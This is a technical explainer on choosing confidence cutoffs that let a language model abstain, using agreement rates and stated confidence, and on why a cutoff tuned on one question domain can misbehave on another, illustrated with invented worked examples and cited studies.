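# Using an abstention cutoff tuned on one question domain in another: agreement rates and stated confidence as black-box signals

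## How a cutoff decides which questions a model answers

Abstention means declining a question when the answer would probably be wrong. Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. A system that abstains well answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right.

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know". Or they can leave the model unchanged, give each answer a number that estimates how likely it is to be right, and withhold every answer whose number falls below a chosen cutoff. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* and stress that training fixes the share of questions the model answers, while an operator can move a cutoff at any time to suit a use that tolerates more or fewer errors. An operator can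 also reuse a cutoff chosen for trivia questions on medical questions without changing anything, but whether it still works there depends on what the number measures.

### Two scores that need only text

Many operators use a model through a company's interface that returns little besides text. A black-box signal is a confidence score computed from that text alone. The two main ones are agreement rate and stated confidence.

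Suppose an operator asks a model ten separate times what year the Suez Canal opened. The replies can differ because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Seven replies give 1869, two give 1859 (the year digging began) and one gives 1867. The agreement rate is the share of replies that give the most common answer, which here is 0.7. If the system answers, it will answer 1869.

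Answers have to be counted by meaning, since "1869" and "It opened in November 1869" are the same answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten samples per question and had a language model judge whether differently worded answers were equivalent. Using twenty samples did not meaningfully improve the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model they tested this on. Ten samples can produce only ten agreement rates, from 0.1 to 1.0, so there are at most ten useful cutoffs. Some studies replace the agreement rate with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning.

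The other black-box signal is stated confidence, which the operator gets by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In one prompt, Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. In another, they asked for the answer first and for the probability in a second request. In a third, they offered phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which they turned into numbers using a survey of 123 people. If the model replies 1869 with probability 0.95, its stated confidence is 0.95, which need not match the agreement rate of 0.7.

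A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and an offer to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that they ranked the questions identically. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model passed on the same question when offered the choice, although answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two in three. Larger models may be more consistent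 than these, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Even so, a cutoff on stated confidence applies only to the exact prompt it was tuned with, just as a cutoff on the agreement rate applies only to one temperature and one number of samples.

Much of the research on cutoffs uses neither agreement rates nor stated confidence, because researchers working with open models can examine their internals. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts confidence scores by the model access they require. This helps in judging which results apply to an operator who sees only text.

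| Score | How an operator gets it | Access needed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Sample several answers and take the share of the most common one | Text | One run per sample |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a probability or a rating | Text | One run, or a short second request |
| Token probability | Read off how probable the model made the words of its answer | Token probabilities | One run |
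| P(True) | Show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short extra request |
| P(IK) | Train an added output on the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly | The model's internals and a training set | About one run, after training |

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). For the canal question, the operator would show the model the question and the proposed answer 1869, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and record the probability the model assigns to (A). This resembles stated confidence, but the number is internal to the model and does not appear in its reply. An operator without token probabilities can approximate it by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies, as Tian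 and colleagues did. P(IK), short for "I know", can't be approximated this way. It needs a trained component, and it scores the question before any answer exists.

Stated confidence is the most widely applicable of these signals. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that it works with any system that outputs language.

### Choosing the cutoff

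The system answers when the score is at or above the cutoff and abstains when it is below. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Error among answered questions, which many papers call selective risk, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Neither measure is enough alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of its questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives many more right ones. These results don't show which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

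To choose a cutoff, an operator needs questions with known answers, a limit on the error rate among answered questions (the error budget), and a signal. The table below shows an invented example with 200 such questions and the agreement rate as the signal. The model answers 150 of them correctly.

| Agreement rate | Questions | Wrong | Share correct | Coverage if the cutoff is here | Error among answered questions |
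|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 4 | 95% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 3 | 90% | 55% | 6.4% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 65% | 8.5% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 7 | 65% | 75% | 12.0% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 7 | 53% | 82.5% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 or less | 35 | 25 | 29% | 100% | 25.0% |

The operator sorts the questions by score and, starting with the highest, adds one group at a time to the answered set, recomputing the error each time. With an error tolerance of 10%, the lowest cutoff that qualifies is 0.8. At that cutoff the system answers 130 questions, gets 11 wrong, and declines the other 70. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) states the general rule: choose the cutoff that gives the greatest coverage while keeping error on the labelled set below the tolerance. The rule works with any signal that gives each answer a single number.

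The error budget applies to the average over all answered questions, so the 20 questions at exactly 0.8, a fifth of them wrong, are answered only because the safer questions above them lower the average. An operator who refused every question with more than a one-in-ten chance of error would set the cutoff at 0.9 and lose ten points of coverage. Chow's rule, which derives a cutoff from the penalties assigned to errors and refusals, also judges each question separately. No cutoff in the table meets a 4% budget, because even unanimous answers are wrong 5% of the time. With that budget, the system can only decline every question, which leaves the error rate among answered questions undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

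With only 11 errors, sampling variation would allow a true error rate of anywhere from about 5% to about 14% at that cutoff, so the error rate on new questions of exactly the same kind could exceed the target. More careful procedures build in a margin. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a study of long-form text, picks a cutoff that keeps error within a small allowance of the target with a chosen probability. The operator can then reuse that cutoff, but only while the model and deployment setting stay fixed.

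### Measuring the signal apart from the cutoff

A cutoff can perform badly because it is set at the wrong value or because the signal it is applied to is poor. Researchers therefore also measure signals without fixing any cutoff.

The risk–coverage curve plots the error among answered questions against coverage as the cutoff loosens. The last two columns of the table give six points on this curve. A better signal gives a lower curve and so a smaller area under it, which many papers report as a single number. Tian and colleagues, however, use "AUC" for the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where a larger area is better.

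Ranking quality is how well a signal scores right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A signal no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The invented set above has an AUROC of 0.84. Only the order of the scores matters. If every score and the cutoff were halved, the system would answer the same questions.

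A score is calibrated if its values match the share of correct answers, so that 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct, and likewise at every other value. Plotting the "share correct" column against the agreement rate gives the reliability curve of the invented set, which is close to calibrated from 0.8 up. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar scores and averages the gaps between score and share correct, weighted by group size. On a set where half the answers are right, a signal that is always 0.5 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish any answer from any other.

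The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between a signal's value and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model was right about the canal, so its stated confidence of 0.95 gives a squared error of 0.0025; a wrong answer would have given 0.90. Lower scores are better, and a constant guess of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score improves when a signal is better calibrated and when it separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, a property forecasters call resolution.

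Which of the two black-box signals does better can depend on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues compared them on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence, converted from five labels to numbers, had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement over ten samples. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. A constant guess of 0.28 would have scored about 0.20. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because its values clustered near the overall share of correct answers. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, its calibrated value never rose above 0.5, so with any higher cutoff the model would have declined every question. Tian and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind with GPT-4 on the trivia set TriviaQA. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.024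 against 0.078 for repeated sampling, but sampling was slightly better on accuracy against coverage, 0.950 to 0.937. On science exam questions, stated confidence was better on both measures.

When an operator tunes a cutoff on labelled questions and then serves more questions of the same kind, what matters is how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A model that claims 95% confidence on average but is right 70% of the time does no harm if its confidence is higher on the questions it gets right, because tuning fits the cutoff to the model's scores. This relies on the labels, so it holds only for the kind of question they came from.

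### What counts as a domain

The tuning domain is the set of questions on which an operator chose the cutoff, and a new domain is a different set on which the operator then uses the same cutoff. How different the new set has to be is partly convention. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), which posed the problem of abstaining when questions move away from familiar material, treats each dataset as a domain. All its datasets ask for a phrase from an accompanying passage, but they differ in where the passages come from (Wikipedia, news articles, web snippets), in the style of the questions, and in whether someone wrote the question from the passage or found a passage for the question afterwards. Under this convention, two sets of questions can be different domains even if they differ only in source.

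Question domains differ most obviously in subject. A difference in difficulty is the easiest to miss, because a cutoff tuned on questions about famous people may be applied to questions about obscure people in the same subject and format. Ghosh and colleagues divided datasets by difficulty, taking the most and least popular fifths of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and splitting the competition problems of the MATH set by level. Answer format can also matter, even when the subject stays the same. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped, calibration worsened, and the models chose the new option too rarely.

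Deployed systems run into all of these differences because tuning requires questions with known answers, which are easiest to get from published test sets or an operator's own past records, while users write their own questions. Kamath and colleagues had search engines and personal assistants in mind, where people often ask about things outside a system's training data. They expected a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, with no label to show which is which. The system still answers at 0.8 and above, but the share of questions that reach 0.8 can change, and so can the share of those answers that are right.

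## What a fixed cutoff does when the questions change

Let S be the score a question receives, t the cutoff, and r(s) the share of correct answers among questions with score s, which is the reliability curve. Coverage is the probability that a question's score reaches the cutoff:

coverage = P(S ≥ t)

The error among answered questions is one minus the average of r over the questions that reach the cutoff:

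error among answered questions = 1 − E[r(S) | S ≥ t]

E stands for an average, and the condition after the bar limits it to questions scored t or higher. Because an agreement rate has only a few possible values, the average is a short weighted sum. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write both quantities as integrals over all possible inputs, which is equivalent.

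Coverage depends only on the score distribution. The error also depends on the reliability curve, but only at or above the cutoff. Neither depends on how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined, so a system can withhold hundreds of correct answers while both numbers look normal or even good.

A new domain can change the score distribution, the reliability curve, or both, and this can change how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC). AUROC follows from the other two, so it adds no term to the formulas, but it affects whether an operator can fix the problem by moving the cutoff. If right and wrong answers get the same scores, no cutoff helps.

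### One cutoff in four domains

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled questions, uses the agreement rate as the signal, and accepts a 12% error rate on answered questions. The invented example below groups agreement rates into three bands to simplify the arithmetic, and the operator places the cutoff only at the bottom of a band. Each cell in the first three rows gives the number of questions in the band and the share the model gets right.

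| | Tuning domain | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement 0.9 or more | 500, 95% | 200, 95% | 500, 80% | 100, 99% |
| Agreement 0.6 to 0.8 | 300, 80% | 500, 80% | 300, 60% | 200, 95% |
| Agreement below 0.6 | 200, 40% | 300, 40% | 200, 20% | 700, 85% |
| Accuracy if the system answered everything | 79.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| Coverage at a cutoff of 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
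| Wrong answers given | 85 | 110 | 220 | 11 |
| Error among answered questions | 10.6% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| Right answers withheld | 80 | 120 | 40 | 595 |

On the tuning domain, a cutoff of 0.9 gives 5% error, but the system answers only half the questions. Answering every question gives 20.5% error. The operator therefore chooses 0.6, where the system answers 800 questions and gets 85 of them (10.6%) wrong.

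In domain A, the model's samples agree less often than on the tuning questions, but an answer with a given agreement rate is just as likely to be right. In domain B, the agreement rates have the same distribution as on the tuning questions, but answers in every band of agreement are wrong more often. Domain C differs in both respects. The samples disagree on most questions, perhaps because the questions have several acceptable answers that the procedure counts separately, yet the most common answer is usually right.

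Coverage is the only outcome in the table that an operator can see without labelled answers, and it is a poor guide to error. It drops by 10 points in domain A, where the error exceeds the budget, and by 50 points in domain C, where the error is a third of what it was on the tuning questions. In domain B, which has by far the highest error, coverage does not change. The model does better on domain C's questions than on the tuning questions, but an operator who saw coverage fall to 30% there might conclude that they were too hard for it. The system could have answered all 1,000 questions in domain C with an error of 11.6%, still within the budget.

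### A broken budget with unchanged scores

Domain A is the least intuitive case, because the error rises even though a given agreement rate, such as 0.7, means the same there as it did during tuning. The budget applies to the average error over all answers, and more of domain A's answers come from the middle band, which has a 20% error rate. That band supplies 500 of the 700 answers in domain A (71%), compared with 300 of 800 (37.5%) on the tuning questions, where the safer top band brought the average down further. With these accuracies, the budget holds only while the middle band supplies less than about 47% of the answers.

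If the reliability curve stays the same and rises with the score, every answered question has a probability of at least r(t) of being right, so the error cannot exceed 1 − r(t), whatever the new score distribution. Here that limit is 20%, which the system would reach if every answered question came from the middle band. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the limit is also 20%, twice the operator's tolerance.

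An operator can make the limit equal to the budget by choosing a cutoff at which even the lowest-scored answers the system gives are right often enough. With a 12% budget, that means r(t) of at least 88%, which requires a cutoff of 0.9 in the invented example. On the tuning domain, the system then declines another 300 questions, 240 of which it would have got right. In domain A, it answers 20% of the questions, with 5% error. The higher cutoff protects only against changes in the score distribution, and in domain B it still gives 20% error.

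Franc and colleagues explain in general why a budget ties a cutoff to one set of questions. They compare three goals: minimising the total penalty for errors and refusals, answering as many questions as possible within an error budget, and making as few errors as possible at a required coverage. They prove that the best policy has the same form for all three. The system answers when the risk of error is below a threshold, declines when it is above, and may have to choose at random among questions exactly at the threshold. For the first goal, the threshold is the penalty for refusing. For the other two, it depends on the distribution of the questions, so it changes when that distribution changes, even if the operator knows the exact risk of every answer.

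In the example, their budget rule would use up the spare part of the 12% budget on the tuning domain by answering about 23 of the 200 lowest-scored questions, chosen at random, each with a 60% chance of a wrong answer. In domain A, the same rule would decline all the lowest-scored questions and answer only 175 of the 500 in the middle band. The highest risk of error at which the rule answers a question falls from 60% to 20%, though the budget and the reliability curve are unchanged.

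Fairness research calls this effect infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers decisions that apply one threshold to risk scores that are equally accurate for every group of people. Precision and false positive rates will generally still differ between the groups, because their risks are distributed differently. On this account, a difference in error rates reflects the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. Likewise, the higher error in domain A does not show that the confidence signal got worse or that the system now answers questions it should have declined. An operator who promised customers an error below 12% has still broken that promise.

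### When the reliability curve moves

Answers in domain B are less accurate than answers with similar scores in the domain where the cutoff was tuned. Kamath and colleagues measured this kind of shift in a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages, using the probability the model gave its chosen answer as the signal. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on questions from the training dataset and about 45% on questions from other datasets. Scores also tended to be lower on the unfamiliar questions, so a fixed cutoff would have reduced coverage, but not by enough to make up for the lost accuracy. Agreement rates and stated confidence shift for different reasons, and this result doesn't show by how much.

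The curve can move even when the model's overall accuracy stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct a simple case in which a score is 0.25 on half of the questions and 0.75 on the other half. In the original domain, the score is perfectly calibrated. In the new domain, answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time, and those scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. In both domains, half of all answers are right and a cutoff of 0.5 gives 50% coverage, but the error rate among answered questions rises from 25% to 75%. A real domain is unlikely to reverse a signal this completely, but the example shows that matching overall accuracy on a sample from each domain is not enough to justify keeping the cutoff. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled questions are not enough to determine whether a score is still calibrated.

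Raising a cutoff can lower accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) applied one cutoff to groups within five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, using the probability a classifier gave to its chosen label as the signal. The researchers chose datasets in which classifiers learn a misleading shortcut, such as guessing a person's hair colour from their gender, that fails for one group in each dataset. On the hair-colour photographs, raising the cutoff lowered accuracy in the worst-served group, because the classifier was more often wrong there when it was more confident. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, raising the cutoff until the system answered half of all questions increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and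 from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

These results show that the limit of 1 − r(t) depends on an assumption that can fail, namely that reliability never falls as scores rise above the cutoff. If it does fall, a change in the score distribution can push the error past the limit, and raising the cutoff can increase the error. The results do not show how often a language model's stated confidence reverses, because the researchers tested classifiers rather than chat models and chose the datasets for their known shortcuts.

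Some of the error in domain B would remain with any signal. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real signals with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With the ideal signal, a model that is right on a share *a* of all questions makes no errors until coverage reaches *a*, and beyond that its accuracy is *a* divided by coverage. In domain B the model is right on 62% of questions, so at 80% coverage the ideal signal leaves an error of 22.5%, and the agreement rate leaves 27.5%. To meet the 12% budget, the system would have to decline at least 30% of the questions even with the ideal signal. On the tuning domain at the same coverage, the ideal signal would leave an error of 0.6%, and the agreement rate leaves 10.6%. Most of the error at that cutoff in domain B therefore comes from the model knowing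 fewer of the answers.

### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Chow's rule, which Franc and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper, replaces the budget with prices. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a refusal costs A, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × E, and declining costs A. Answering is cheaper when (1 − q) × E < A, which rearranges to:

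answer if q > 1 − A/E

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer whenever the probability of being right exceeds 0.75. Under this rule, the decision on a question doesn't depend on how hard the other questions are.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) presents the rule as a scoring scheme for tests. It proposes that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. The penalty is one point when t is 0.5 and nine points when t is 0.9. The pass-or-answer offer that Ghosh and colleagues put to their models works the same way.

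The two versions give slightly different thresholds for what sounds like the same ratio because they penalize refusals differently. A penalty of four points for a wrong answer against one point for a right answer gives a threshold of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the same figure for a yes-or-no classifier when false alarms are four times as bad as misses. With the 0.8 threshold, a refusal loses something only when the answer would have been right. With the 0.75 threshold, every refusal carries the same penalty, as it would if each declined question went to a paid human reviewer.

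Chow's rule sets a threshold on the probability that an answer is correct, so the operator uses the tuning domain's reliability curve to convert agreement rates into probabilities. With a threshold of 0.75, the top two bands qualify on the tuning questions (95% and 80% right) and the bottom band does not (40%), so the agreement cutoff is again 0.6. The table gives the total penalty per 1,000 questions, counting 1 for a refusal and 4 for a wrong answer.

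| Policy | Tuning domain | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 820 | 1,160 | 1,520 | 464 |
| Cutoff at 0.6 | 540 | 740 | 1,080 | 744 |
| Cutoff at 0.9 | 600 | 840 | 900 | 904 |
| Decline everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In domain A, the old cutoff still gives the lowest penalty, although the error rate among answered questions is now 15.7%. The penalty is higher than in the tuning domain because the questions are harder for the model. In domain B, the middle band is now right only 60% of the time, below the threshold of 0.75, and keeping the old cutoff gives a higher penalty than switching the system off. In domain C, the lowest band is right 85% of the time, so the system should answer those questions too.

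A cost-based cutoff is still the best one in a new domain if answers scored at or above it still have at least the required probability of being right and answers scored below it still do not. The score can be badly calibrated away from the cutoff. If the top band in domain A were 85% right instead of 95%, the total cost would rise but the best cutoff would stay the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a score calibrated only at the threshold is enough for one ratio of costs. If that ratio changes, the threshold moves to a part of the scale where the score may be very unreliable.

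*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested how much local calibration matters for models that return a decision with a confidence score. It assumed that a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten human reviews, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.9. For a well-calibrated model, this threshold cost 0.248 per item without tuning, compared with 0.234 for the cutoff that minimised cost on a labelled calibration set. For a poorly calibrated multilingual model, it cost 0.99 per item. If a review counts as one unit, that is almost no saving over sending every item to a reviewer, which would cost 1.00. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single fitted number, lowered the cost to 0.79.

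When the same study weighted errors a hundred times as heavily as reviews, the threshold rose to 0.99 and the results became less orderly. For one model, a cutoff fitted to labelled data depended on only a handful of errors and gave a loss of 0.90 on new data, compared with 0.59 for the untuned threshold. For another, temperature scaling raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01, because a single adjustment to the whole confidence scale need not be accurate at the high end. An operator with a strict standard therefore needs good calibration at high confidence, where there are the fewest errors to measure it with.

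A cost-based cutoff does not fix the error rate, but it implies an upper limit on it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) show that if a system answers only when its true probability of being right exceeds p, its accuracy on answered questions must be at least p, because that accuracy is an average of probabilities above p. They call this idealised behaviour rather than a guarantee. In their own experiment, they trained a four-billion-parameter model to read a target p in the prompt and decide whether to answer, without a separate score or cutoff. On average over eight test sets, as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 0.9 target, accuracy was therefore about nine points too low.

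Cost-based cutoffs also require the operator to decide in advance how many refusals are as bad as one wrong answer. Franc and colleagues note that this can be hard when the two harms are measured in different units. A hospital may find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to decide how many hours of a doctor's time are as bad as a missed diagnosis. If the hospital must then meet that rate in every department, Chow's rule can't replace the error limit, and a cutoff tuned in one department needs checking in the next.

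### Why equal ranking quality does not validate a shared cutoff

Researchers often report a signal's AUROC in several domains, but similar values don't justify using one cutoff in all of them. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.81 on the tuning domain, 0.76 in A, 0.74 in B and 0.62 in C. Domain C has the lowest error at the shared cutoff, even though the agreement rate ranks answers worst there.

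A fixed cutoff can behave differently in two domains even when the AUROC is the same in both. Suppose that in a new domain the model's answers are as good as on the tuning questions, but it agrees with itself more. The 500 questions from the top band all score 1.0, the 300 from the middle band score 0.9, and the 200 from the bottom band score 0.7. The order of the questions has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.81, but with the cutoff at 0.6 the system now answers everything, with 20.5% error. If the model instead agrees with itself less, so that the three groups score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the AUROC is again 0.81, but the system answers only half the questions, with 5% error. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its AUROC the same in every domain, but such a transformation can move scores across a fixed cutoff.

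AUROC also doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong. On the tuning questions, 90% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong answers score 0.6 or higher. If another domain had the same score distributions for right and wrong answers, but the model were right on only half of the questions, the AUROC would still be 0.81. At a cutoff of 0.6, the system would give about 450 right answers and 207 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, an error rate of about 32%. Even at a cutoff of 0.9 the error rate would be about 17%, so no cutoff in the example could meet the 12% budget.

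Recalibration passes scores through a fitted curve so that they match observed accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibrating with a rising curve does little for abstention, since it rarely changes the order of the answers. That is correct if the operator then chooses a new cutoff, but if the cutoff stays fixed, the same curve can change which questions the system answers, for better or worse.

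Afrin and Shihab found that a fixed cutoff did harm when the kind of task changed. They asked eight open models, with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, to judge another model's answers by stating the probability that each was correct, so the stated confidence was about someone else's answers. They then fitted a recalibration curve on seven kinds of task and applied it to the eighth, accepting any answer scored 0.5 or higher. Coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and by their measure the decisions got worse on average. Recalibrating with a curve that rises throughout leaves the trade-off between error and coverage unchanged, so a check of ranking quality would not have revealed the problem. Each kind of task had only 40 items, which makes the individual results noisy, but the averages cover 64 pairings of judge and task.

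## Why the same agreement rate means different things in different domains

An agreement rate of 0.7 means only that seven of ten sampled answers matched. How strongly this suggests that the answer is right depends on how easily samples could match by chance and how often the model repeats the same mistake, both of which vary between domains.

### How many answers a question allows

Suppose a model knows nothing about a yes/no question and picks each of its ten answers at random, with equal chances. The agreement rate reaches 0.7 if at least seven samples are "yes" or at least seven are "no". Both can't happen at once, so the two chances add up:

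2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 2^10 = 352 / 1,024 = 34.4%

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which seven, eight, nine or all ten samples can land on one answer. For a question with c options, n samples and a cutoff of m matching answers, the sum is:

P(agreement ≥ m/n) = c × Σ C(n, k) × (1/c)^k × (1 − 1/c)^(n − k), for k from m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The formula needs m to be more than half of n, so that only one option can reach it. With four options and a cutoff of 0.7, it gives:

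4 × (120 × 27 + 45 × 9 + 10 × 3 + 1) / 4^10 = 14,704 / 1,048,576 = 1.4%

| Options | Agreement 0.6 or more | 0.7 or more | 0.8 or more | 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.4% | 34.4% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.17% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.009% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

When an open question has thousands of possible answers, random guesses almost never reach an agreement rate of 0.7. The lowest possible agreement rate also depends on the number of possible answers. Ten answers to a yes/no question always have an agreement rate of at least 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the model never abstains on these questions.

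The same agreement cutoff can produce different error rates and coverage in different domains. Suppose that in both domains a model knows the answers to half the questions, gives those answers every time, and guesses on the rest. On four-option questions, a cutoff of 0.7 gives 50.7% coverage and 1.0% error. On yes/no questions, the same cutoff gives 67.2% coverage and 12.8% error. Getting the error below 5% on the yes/no questions would take a cutoff of 0.8.

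An unsure model usually leans towards one answer, and any lean makes high agreement more likely, so the percentages in the table are minimums. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this lean by taking eight answers to each of 1,171 questions and computing the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model spread its wrong answers evenly, that chance would be about 0.33 on four-option questions and 0.11 on ten-option questions. For the open model Qwen3, in two sizes and with its reasoning mode on or off, it was between 0.61 and 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and between 0.59 and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Most of the extra options attracted few wrong answers, so an operator can't correct a cutoff by putting the printed number of options into the formula.

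Wrong answers matched less often on open-ended mathematics problems, at rates of 0.30 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and 0.10 to 0.26 on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The binomial calculation is therefore right about the direction of the difference for real models, but not about the exact percentages. These measurements cover only questions on which a model gave at least two wrong answers.

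Guessing also limits ranking quality, because a lucky guess and an unlucky one can have the same agreement rate. Let K be the share of questions the model knows and g the chance that a guess is right. Accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K) × g, and Althoubi derives a ceiling on AUROC of:

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × g/a

Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions. By this reasoning, it could answer about 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. The agreement rate scored 0.605, against a ceiling of 0.735. With the same 18%, the ceiling would be 0.65 on yes/no questions and close to 1 on open-ended ones. The formula assumes that a model either can answer without guessing or guesses evenly. The matching wrong answers contradict this assumption, so the formula is only a rough guide.

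### Sampling settings

An agreement rate is an estimate from a small sample. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time in the long run, that answer appears in at least seven of ten samples in 38% of runs. With fifty samples, it reaches the same share in only about 10% of runs. So if an operator tunes a cutoff of 0.7 with fifty samples and later draws only ten to save money, the system will answer many more questions like this one. How much the error rises depends on how many such questions the domain contains.

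Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that taking more samples helped more on ambiguous questions than on clearly worded ones. They used PaLM, a Google language model, and scored each answer by the share of samples that matched the model's answer at temperature zero, a measure close to the agreement rate. They then measured the largest coverage at which 80% of the answers were right. Going from three samples to ten raised that coverage from 43.3% to 45.4% on clearly worded questions that people had typed into Google, and from 16.7% to 26.2% on ambiguous questions.

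With few samples, the agreement rate can also take only a few values. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, compared three further answers with a first one, so the only possible scores were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Moving a cutoff by one step then changes whether the model answers or abstains on every question tied at a given score, and the number of tied questions depends on the domain.

Some systems stop sampling early to save money. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule that keeps sampling until the most common answer's share passes a fixed threshold. This inflates the agreement score, since two matching answers already give 1.0. In one version that Sethi tested, the system draws two samples and continues up to four while agreement is below 0.75. Under this rule, random guesses on a yes/no question would reach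 0.75 three times in four, compared with 62.5% of the time if the system always drew four, so a cutoff tuned on one procedure does not fit the other.

Sampling temperature affects agreement rates more in some domains than in others. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A model that splits 60/40 between two answers at temperature 1.0 then splits 69/31, and the chance that at least seven of ten samples agree rises from 44% to 64%. A 50/50 split stays the same, and a nearly certain answer barely changes. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts agreement much more in a domain where the model mildly prefers one answer than in a domain where its preferences are firm. The effect is harder to predict for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, because temperature acts on every step. Cole and colleagues sampled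 at 0.5 and Althoubi at 0.6, so even the same agreement rate on the same question would not mean quite the same thing in their two studies.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can also change what an agreement rate means. Althoubi switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off without changing its weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten combinations of dataset and model size, by a median of 13 percentage points. The model was also wrong less often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement ranked answers slightly worse with reasoning on. An operator who turns reasoning on should expect both the score distribution and the reliability curve to change.

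### Counting two answers as the same

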